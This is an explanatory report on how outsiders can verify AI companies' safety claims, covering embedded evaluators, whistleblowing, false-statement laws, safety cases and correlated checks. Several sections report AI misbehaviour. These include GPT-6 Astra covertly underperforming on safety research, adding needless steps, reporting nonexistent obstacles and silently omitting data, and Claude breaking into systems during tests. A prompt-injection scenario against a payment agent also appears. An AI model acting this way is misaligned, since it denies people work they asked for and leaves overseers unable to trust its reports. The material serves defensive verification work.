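AI companies have come closest to Gujarat's system on payment. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. This removes the pressure that comes with a fee, but the evaluator still depends on the company, which can decline to renew its access and leave it with little to publish. Random assignment would remove that threat, but neither company uses it.

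Repeat checks are also missing. OpenAI has four assessors, but each covers a different subject, so they will not test one another's conclusions. It would cost little to have a second team repeat a random tenth of the first team's work, and the auditors in Gujarat knew that their work could be repeated in this way.

### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the most directly relevant to interviews. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although they can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but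 has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

Assessors approached by an employee who is not on the list must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

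Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against publishing employees' mistakes or rumours. But if an engineer told Apollo that a safety review on file never took place, and no document proved it, Apollo could not report this unless OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would at least warn a careful reader.

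These limits may leave some questions open. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo's right to describe the conditions of its work is therefore valuable. If it reports no sign of subversion, readers can see whether it could have found any.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), also lets the company ask for publication delays. A delay can do as much damage as a deletion if customers adopt the model in the meantime.

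The scope of the assessments matters even more than the redactions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. These are useful studies of models, but an auditor would need a different assignment to find out whether a safety review took place or whether a model card left out a bad result. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices and incidents, so it is the better test of whether outsiders can catch a false record.

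GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate a dispute. Continuous assessment makes lying harder because a company can prepare for a six-week visit, but it would have to keep up a false account for much longer with six outsiders working in its offices.

### What insiders know

A company may tell an assessor whom to speak to, but it cannot control what every employee tells a regulator or a journalist. An insider may know which records are false, while an auditor checking a random sample may miss them. Suppose the five false approvals in the example company's trail all date from the evening of 9 March, when the agent made 40 payments. An employee who mentions that date would reduce the auditor's search from 10,000 records to 40.

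Tips uncover more workplace fraud than any other method. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated. The 1,921 cases in *Occupational Fraud 2024* came to light in these ways, among others:

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 14% |
| Management review | 13% |
| External audit | 3% |

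Employees gave just over half of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. The figures include only detected frauds, and most of the cases involved employees who stole from their employer. Only 5 percent involved false financial statements, the category closest to misleading outsiders about a company's AI. An employer wants to hear about theft from itself, but if the managers ordered the lie, an internal hotline delivers the tip to the people responsible. Daihatsu's staff never used their internal hotline to report the fraud, and the insider who did speak up went to an outside body.

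California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks at developers of the most powerful AI models. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to a manager with power to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An accountant who noticed a false record would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law.

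The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office runs an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff.

Legal protection does not remove the fear of losing a job. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they may discourage others from talking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, has since said that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that week, although the company had already publicly promised them employee-like access.

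### When the tip is false

An insider's report is also an accountability record, and its author may be lying. A dismissed engineer might want revenge, and a competitor might pose as an employee. A company could plant a false tip and let the auditor disprove it, to discredit a true one that arrives later. More often the insider is honest but has seen only part of what happened. For example, they may have seen a blank approval screen without knowing that it had failed to load.

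The auditor can test the tip without judging the person who sent it. A useful tip contains checkable details, such as a date, a file name or the name of a colleague who was present. The auditor then collects the evidence from its source, as with any other record, because the tipster could have altered a screenshot. Two tips count as separate evidence only if the second person did not hear the story from the first.

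The company's own seals can help an auditor check a leaked record. Suppose an insider leaks a test log with 31 harmful replies, and its hash matches one that the company registered in a transparency log in April, so the company cannot dismiss the leaked file as a forgery. If the hashes differ, the insider may have altered the file, or the company may have sealed a false version and kept the true one out of the transparency log. The auditor would have to examine the test system to find out which.

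Checking a tip can also expose the person who sent it. If the auditor asks only for the approvals of 9 March, the company may work out who noticed them. Asking for all of March's approvals takes more time but hides which ones prompted the request. It is also good practice to let the company respond to the substance of an accusation before publication, since a wrong accusation can do lasting damage.

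Insiders are protected even if they are honestly mistaken. SB 53 covers employees with reasonable cause to believe what they report, and the EU directive protects people with reasonable grounds for their belief. The directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

### Laws against false statements

Whether a lie is worth the risk depends partly on what happens if it is discovered. Some recent AI laws make false statements punishable in themselves.

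| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements by large developers in the safety reporting that the act requires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
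| EU AI Act, general rule | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from the authorities | €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rule for general-purpose models | The same, in reply to a request from the Commission | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026 |

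SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The ban also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This would protect a company that published an honest mistake, but it might also protect one whose managers deliberately avoided asking about bad results. An insider's messages could then be the deciding evidence.

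The example company would probably not be liable under SB 53 even if it had invented its 12 harmful replies. Under the act, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An agent that sends fraudulent payments is unlikely to cause that much harm. The two EU rules cover replies to official requests, so a false number in a public model card would not break them unless an authority asked about it and the company gave the same false number in its reply.

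General consumer law covers such a number in most places, and US authorities have already used it against AI companies. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the commission, independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53 percent. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals and claimed a very low rate of serious errors. The state's attorney general considered the figures probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures in future. Both settlements secured promises about future claims but no fine, so they don't show that publishing a false score is expensive.

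California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is a much larger test. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive in the complaint. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he describes.

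Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the legal grounds as consumer protection and public nuisance, and none of the three reports mentions SB 53. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in. The court has not ruled on any of the claims.

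Bonta argues that nobody outside OpenAI knows the extent of the problem. His office served the company with an investigative subpoena in September and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. He has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

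## Testing a safety case whose author may be hiding a hazard

A system can be dangerous even if every statement in its safety case is true. The author chooses which hazards to discuss, how to word each claim and what to assume, so an author who wants to hide a hazard can leave it out. A subpoena can force the company to hand over its files, but these may only confirm that the statements are true. The verifier therefore has to test the reasoning in the safety case as well as the records behind it.

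### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the agent is safe enough to deploy". Evidence is whatever supports it, such as test results or logs, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The example company's tree is short:

- Top claim: the agent is safe enough to deploy.
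  - Argument: harm requires two failures, because the model has to comply and a person has to approve.
    - Claim 1: the model seldom complies with harmful requests.
      - Evidence: the model card (12 of 1,000).
      - Assumption: real attacks resemble the 1,000 test requests.
    - Claim 2: a person stops any harmful action that the model attempts.
      - Evidence: the audit trail, with an approval for every risky action in 10,000 runs.
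      - Assumption: the person can tell that an action is harmful.
    - Claim 3: the safety board accepted the remaining risk.
      - Evidence: the minutes of 14 May.

Suppose all the evidence is accurate, but in each of the 1,000 test requests a user openly asked for something harmful. In real use, the agent also reads emails from strangers. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails it a hidden instruction to send the next payment to a new account. The agent treats the instruction as part of its work and prepares the payment, with the summary "March invoice, usual supplier". A manager reads the summary and approves the payment.

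The model card is still accurate because no user made a harmful request, and the audit trail is accurate because a manager did approve the payment. But one email got past both the model and the manager, which the safety case treats as independent barriers. If 1.2 percent of attacks got past the model, and managers independently missed 5 percent of the resulting bad payments, 6 attacks in 10,000 would succeed. If the model instead follows 10 percent of deceptive emails, and managers who see only its summary miss half of the resulting payments, 500 in 10,000 succeed.

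### Listing the hazards first

The verifier should list possible hazards before opening the safety case, because a reader who has already seen the author's list tends to check only the hazards on it.

The verifier's list of hazards can start from what the system can do. The example company's agent answers email, moves money and manages files. Trouble could start with a user, a stranger whose message the agent reads, a mistake by the model or a fault in the harness. The verifier asks what the worst plausible outcome would be for each of the twelve combinations. Considering how a stranger could get the agent to move money, for example, leads quickly to the fraudulent invoice. Published incidents with similar agents will add more hazards, and so will the customers and support staff who deal with the agent every day.

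A hazard missing from the author's list doesn't prove concealment, because the author may not have thought of it or may have covered it in another document. The verifier should ask for earlier drafts, notes of meetings where staff raised hazards, and the reasons for leaving any out. If an April draft covers deceptive emails and the May version does not, the verifier can ask who removed that hazard and why.

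### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is any fact, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone. The claim that it can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes.

A simple way to find defeaters is to add "unless" to every step, including those that connect the evidence to the claims.

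| Step in the safety case | Possible defeater | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model seldom complies | Unless the harmful instruction arrives in an email | Send the agent emails with hidden instructions |
| A person stops harmful actions | Unless the approval screen shows only the agent's summary | Look at the screen, and plant some bad payments with the company's consent |
| Harm requires two failures | Unless one event causes both | Run the same deceptive email through the model and the manager |
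| The board accepted the remaining risk | Unless the board never saw the unresolved hazards | Read the papers that the board received |

Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature are too general to help, and amount to "Unless it doesn't work". A useful defeater describes how the failure would happen, so that somebody can test for it.

### Following the claims that matter back to their source

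To find the claims that matter most, the verifier supposes that each one is false and asks whether the top claim would still hold. If the example company's safety case also mentioned a security certificate for its offices, that certificate could be worthless without making the agent more dangerous. The top claim depends much more on claims 1 and 2, because if either is false, only one barrier remains.

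The verifier then traces the evidence for each claim the safety case depends on back to its original source. For both barriers, that source is the company's own software. Nobody has tested the assumption that real attacks resemble the 1,000 requests. Assumptions like this are easy to overlook because there is no document to authenticate. If the safety case cites an independent review, the verifier should also find out what the reviewers read.

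### Asking what would have changed the conclusion

Would the company have delayed the release if the model had complied with 40 requests in 1,000 instead of 12? If its managers would have released the agent after any plausible result, the test had no bearing on the decision.

A company can invent a release limit after seeing the result, so the verifier should look for a limit with a trusted timestamp from before the test. The result also has to meet that limit after allowing for sampling error. If a test finds 12 harmful replies in 1,000, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 percent, which is not quite enough to establish that the true rate is below a limit of 2 percent.

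If no limit was recorded, the auditor can ask each member of the safety board separately what figure would have made them refuse. The auditor can also look at past decisions. A release delayed because of a bad result can show that the company's test results affect its decisions. If every safety case has ended in approval, the products may be good or the board may never refuse.

### What a defeater card records

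Verifiers and authors need somewhere to keep these challenges, or an awkward one will vanish between drafts. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, drew 16 documentation criteria from them and designed a standard card. Each card has an identifier, type, version, date and status (such as open, mitigated or residual), followed by six questions. For the fraudulent invoice, an open card might contain these entries:

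| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does it challenge? | Claims 1 and 2, and the argument that harm requires two failures. The verifier found the hazard by listing what strangers can send. |
| Why does it matter? | The tests contain no hidden instructions. A successful attack could move any amount the agent is allowed to pay. |
| Who examined it? | One specialist in payment fraud and one in agent security |
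| When does it arise? | Whenever the agent reads outside email, from the first day of use |
| Where does it apply? | The email reader, the payment tool and the approval screen |
| How will the company respond? | Show managers the original email and account number. A convincing forgery could still succeed. |

The card also keeps objections and replies, including the reasons for dismissing a defeater. A dishonest author who wants to call the hazard unrealistic has to put that judgement in writing. The verifier should hold a copy and decide when to close the card.

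A completed card can still hide a gap. In Gohar and colleagues' drone example, the system for avoiding other aircraft becomes uncertain when its sensors disagree, which delayed its evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. The card lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter among the causes, but the proposed remedy only keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which does nothing about radar clutter. The card leaves the defeater open and states that the failure of several sensors remains a risk, so a careful reader can see the mismatch.

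Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors make a safety case look robust by including many minor defeaters and omitting or misclassifying the serious ones. Cards written by the author cannot prevent this, so the best defence is the verifier's own list of hazards. Gohar and colleagues demonstrate their cards on two systems but leave user studies for later, so nobody has measured whether the cards help reviewers find more hazards.

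### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009) that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct.

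The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. It worked for a project team in the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups.

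According to the review, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job properly. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. The team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed the duct fire as "tolerable".

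QinetiQ was supposed to catch such mistakes. Haddon-Cave found that it had never clarified its role and had sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, who asked no intelligent questions. It then supported the sign-off without having read any of BAE Systems' reports, so readers could infer nothing about the hazards from its support.

The manufacturer's list of hazards already included the duct fire, so an independent list was not essential here. A reader needed to ask which hazards were still open and why anyone was ready to sign. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have prevented the loss. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, which turned the safety case into paperwork. The people involved had already decided that the aircraft was safe, so an open hazard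 could not change their conclusion.

### METR's review of a safety case from Anthropic

The first part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning that an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued, in eight claims, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Among the claims are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough hazards. If that claim is false, the conclusion could be false even if all the other claims are true.

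The evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They started before Anthropic announced broader access for METR, and read only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method, but none in the conclusions.

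Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The difference matters for the next model because confidence in safeguards might carry over to a more capable system, but confidence that a system is too weak to do great harm won't last as systems improve.

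Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a reassuring result is weak evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have checked every step of the argument without discovering this.

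The reviewers had not examined the underlying records, so they tested the internal report's reasoning but not its honesty. If Anthropic had left a hazard out of the internal version as well, the reviewers would probably have missed it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on more evidence, including written answers and interviews with staff.

METR has criticised some of the safety evidence Anthropic has shown it. In March 2026 METR (2026) objected that an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 might be weaker than it looked because the model could recognise tests. Two months later METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

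METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, with deeper access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that, in METR's view, the public report "overall understates" how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

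Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of that acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may well be a good reason for secrecy, but a company hiding a hazard could give the same one. A verifier outside the arrangement has to rely on METR's statement that it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

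In a filing for its stock market listing dated 26 October, Anthropic told investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies list many risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not an admission that the monitoring has failed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet verify arguments like these in the ordinary sense, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A verifier can still find open hazards and missing evidence, but may have to report that neither side has shown the system to be safe or unsafe.

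### Evidence written by an AI system

In Anthropic's report, the company's own model, Claude, also reviews the misalignment assessment. AI companies increasingly use models to write tests, run them, grade the answers and search the logs. Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding* that security analysis has traditionally assumed that people examine an object that takes no part in the examination. That assumption fails with AI agents, because the model produces some of the evidence and can mislead a company whose staff are all honest.

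OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when they used it for safety research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's study, describes one researcher whose project on sabotage by models stalled for days, then progressed quickly after a switch to another model.

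To test the suspicion, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

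OpenAI then removed various runs to see where the gap came from.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where the model's reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where the reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which the model neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back, so a monitor looking for such a decision would miss them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Ethical doubt was a better clue but a poor basis for an alarm, because it appeared in 7.9 percent of the reasoning records from staff's everyday safety work and 2.9 percent of those from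 capabilities work, and doubt does not show that the model did anything wrong.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research. Its simplest explanation is excessive caution, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI did not find the exact cause and could not rule out motives that Astra's reasoning did not reveal. For a safety case, Astra's failure to disclose what it left out matters more than its motive. When a researcher asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. It also removed some samples from safety tests without clearly explaining why.

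The example company could have the same problem while trying to fix its safety case. Suppose it asks a model to assemble 300 deceptive emails and test the agent on them. The model judges the most effective emails too dangerous, leaves them out without saying so, and reports that the agent resisted all 300. The company's staff seal the result in good faith, and neither the seal nor an attestation would reveal the missing emails.

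The company can supply 20 of the emails itself, keep a list of them and check afterwards that the test used every one. If the model drops 30 percent of emails at random, the chance that it keeps all 20 is below one in 1,000. If it drops 5 percent, the chance is about 36 percent, so this check reliably detects only heavy filtering. It also fails if the model drops only the emails it writes itself. A person or a different model should therefore repeat part of the work. The company can also use OpenAI's method by describing the same task in neutral terms and comparing the results.

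Disclosing such problems openly is a good sign, but it doesn't solve them. OpenAI admits in its system card for Astra, quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A verifier who reads that a model failed to show a dangerous ability should therefore ask for evidence that it was trying.

AI searches can also miss evidence without any reluctance on the model's part. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had unintentionally missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material METR had requested, and they contained a fourth incident.

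Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but even this much larger search leaves open whether Claude overlooks certain kinds of misconduct by Claude. A verifier could ask a person or another company's model to read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared and some that the first scan didn't select.

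## Combining the checks and reporting what they establish

By the end of an investigation, a verifier may hold a sealed record, a bank's list of payments, outside test results, interview notes and an employee's tip. Several of these sources may have missed the same falsehood, so the verifier needs to know what each can detect and which ones fail together.

### Which check detects which falsification

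The two tables below assume that the producer lied before sealing the record. "Yes" means the check exposes the falsehood whenever it covers the event. "Part" means success also depends on something the verifier cannot arrange, such as a careless forger or an employee willing to talk.

| Falsification | Seal | Reading | Second record | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No: nobody sealed the missing event | Part: a gap in the numbering or totals may remain | Yes: the outside record contains the event | Part: runs outside the enclave leave no trace |
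| Rewrite | No: the chain starts from the altered entry | Part: a careless change contradicts another figure | Yes: the outside record has the original | Yes: the published program writes the result itself |
| Fabrication | Part: a timestamp exposes backdating | Part: copied text or impossible numbers may stand out | Yes: the outside record has no matching event | Yes: the producer would have to forge the chip's signature |
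| Substitution | No: a seal does not show which model ran | No: a real test of another model looks consistent | Part: an outside host or provider may know which model ran | Yes: the hash identifies the tested model |
| Unauthorised approval | Part: the signature shows whose key signed, not who used it | Part: 300 approvals in a minute look wrong, one false name does not | Part: login records show an account, not a person | Part: the harness did not invent the click, but anyone could have made it |
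| Hidden hazard | No: the seal covers only what the author wrote | Part: a reader with an independent list of hazards may see the gap | No: it covers past events, not neglected risks | No: the program runs only the tests it receives |

| Falsification | Repeated test | Human audit | Insider report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Part: a worse score suggests dropped results, but says little about a past event | Part: tracing needs an outside source that lists the events | Part: whoever deleted the result may speak |
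| Rewrite | Part: a changed score will not reproduce, but a changed log entry may | Part: the auditor needs a surviving original or an honest witness | Part: the tester may remember the true figure |
| Fabrication | Part: an invented answer can resemble a real one | Part: people who invent a meeting may contradict each other | Part: someone listed as present may deny it |
| Substitution | Yes: an anonymous customer gets the released model | Part: build logs or staff may reveal the swap | Part: test engineers often know which version ran |
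| Unauthorised approval | No: a new run does not involve the original manager | Part: staff records show who had authority, but a manager may lie about who clicked | Part: the stand-in may admit it |
| Hidden hazard | Part: the tester has to think of the hazard first | Part: old drafts may show that somebody removed it | Part: whoever raised the hazard may raise it again outside |

The marks for seals, readers and second records rest partly on Dai and colleagues' experiments with agent logs, at least for omissions, rewrites and fabrications. Most of the other marks follow from how each check works, and nobody has measured a rate for them. The "Yes" marks hold only if the second producer does not collude with the first and somebody other than the producer controls the attested machine.

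No check reliably exposes an unauthorised approval or a hidden hazard. Both depend on what people knew and intended, so the verifier has to rely on interviews, old drafts and insiders. Insiders may speak only in general terms. For example, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said the companies building AI are not nearly careful enough. Such criticism gives a verifier reason to examine the reports more closely, but it does not show which of them, if any, are false.

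### Why two checks are not twice as good

Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of false records. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). But checks often miss a falsehood for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. For example, an auditor and an AI model that both read the harness's log will both accept a convincing approval that the harness invented.

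The correlation ρ measures how closely the misses go together. It is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss the same records. If each check misses with probability p, both miss with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Out of every 100 false records, the first check misses 20. The second finds 8 of those, whereas an independent check would find 16.

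If the two checks have different miss rates, a and b, the formula becomes ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). If the second check misses half of all false records and ρ is still 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.1 + 0.1, or 20 percent. This equals the first check's own miss rate, so the second check catches no false records that the first one misses.

Adding reviewers to a panel runs into the same limit. If n reviewers' errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the panel is worth

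n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. This is a statement about how precisely the panel's average error is known, not about how often its majority is right. With ρ at 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8, and no panel can be worth more than 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, such as whether one contradicted the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

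Using better models does not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.88 to 3.83 independent judges. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the majority of the three leading models. These tests did not ask models to look for lies, so the correlation could be higher or lower for accountability records.

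Safety engineers face a similar question when they support one claim with two arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example in which each argument alone justifies 49 percent confidence. If the arguments are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26 percent, so confidence rises to 74 percent. Confidence stays at 49 percent if both arguments remove the same doubts, and reaches 98 percent if they remove entirely different doubts. A verifier who cannot show that two checks are independent should therefore claim no more than the stronger check supports alone.

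Passing a second check can reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert who wants to know whether a safety system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. In one example, the expert starts out 80 percent sure that it does. The system then passes 10,006 tests, which raises confidence to 99.96 percent. Engineers also prove that the system matches its specification, and confidence falls to 96.7 percent. In the model, a wrong specification is easier to satisfy than a right one, so the proof makes the expert doubt the specification and therefore the system.

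In another of their examples, the second argument cut the remaining doubt from 12 percent to 4.5 percent. Littlewood and Wright searched for inputs that would produce the odd result, and they don't say whether real experts would hold such beliefs. But a verifier can meet the same pattern. If the example company's audit trail passes every check, the approvals may be sound, or the company's rule for "risky" may exclude almost everything.

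The verifier can rarely measure ρ, because that takes a set of records already known to be false. With the company's consent, the verifier could plant false records and see which checks miss the same ones. Otherwise, it can write down what each check relies on. If the company's own test and the outsider's test both use the company's grader, both will count the same half-answers as refusals, and the verifier should treat the two tests as one check on that point.

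### Grading an audit's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) applies this reasoning to whole audits of AI agents. Its protocol grades the independence of the auditor, the technology and the evidence from 0 to 3, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Grade | Auditor | Technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
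| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and host as the audited agent | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Another version of the model, with shared tools, filters or host | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | Another vendor's model and other tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records whose latest hash an outsider holds |
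| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware or mathematical proofs |

An auditor who cannot find out which model and tools the company uses scores at most 1 for technology. AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person with the power to refuse must sign the opinion.

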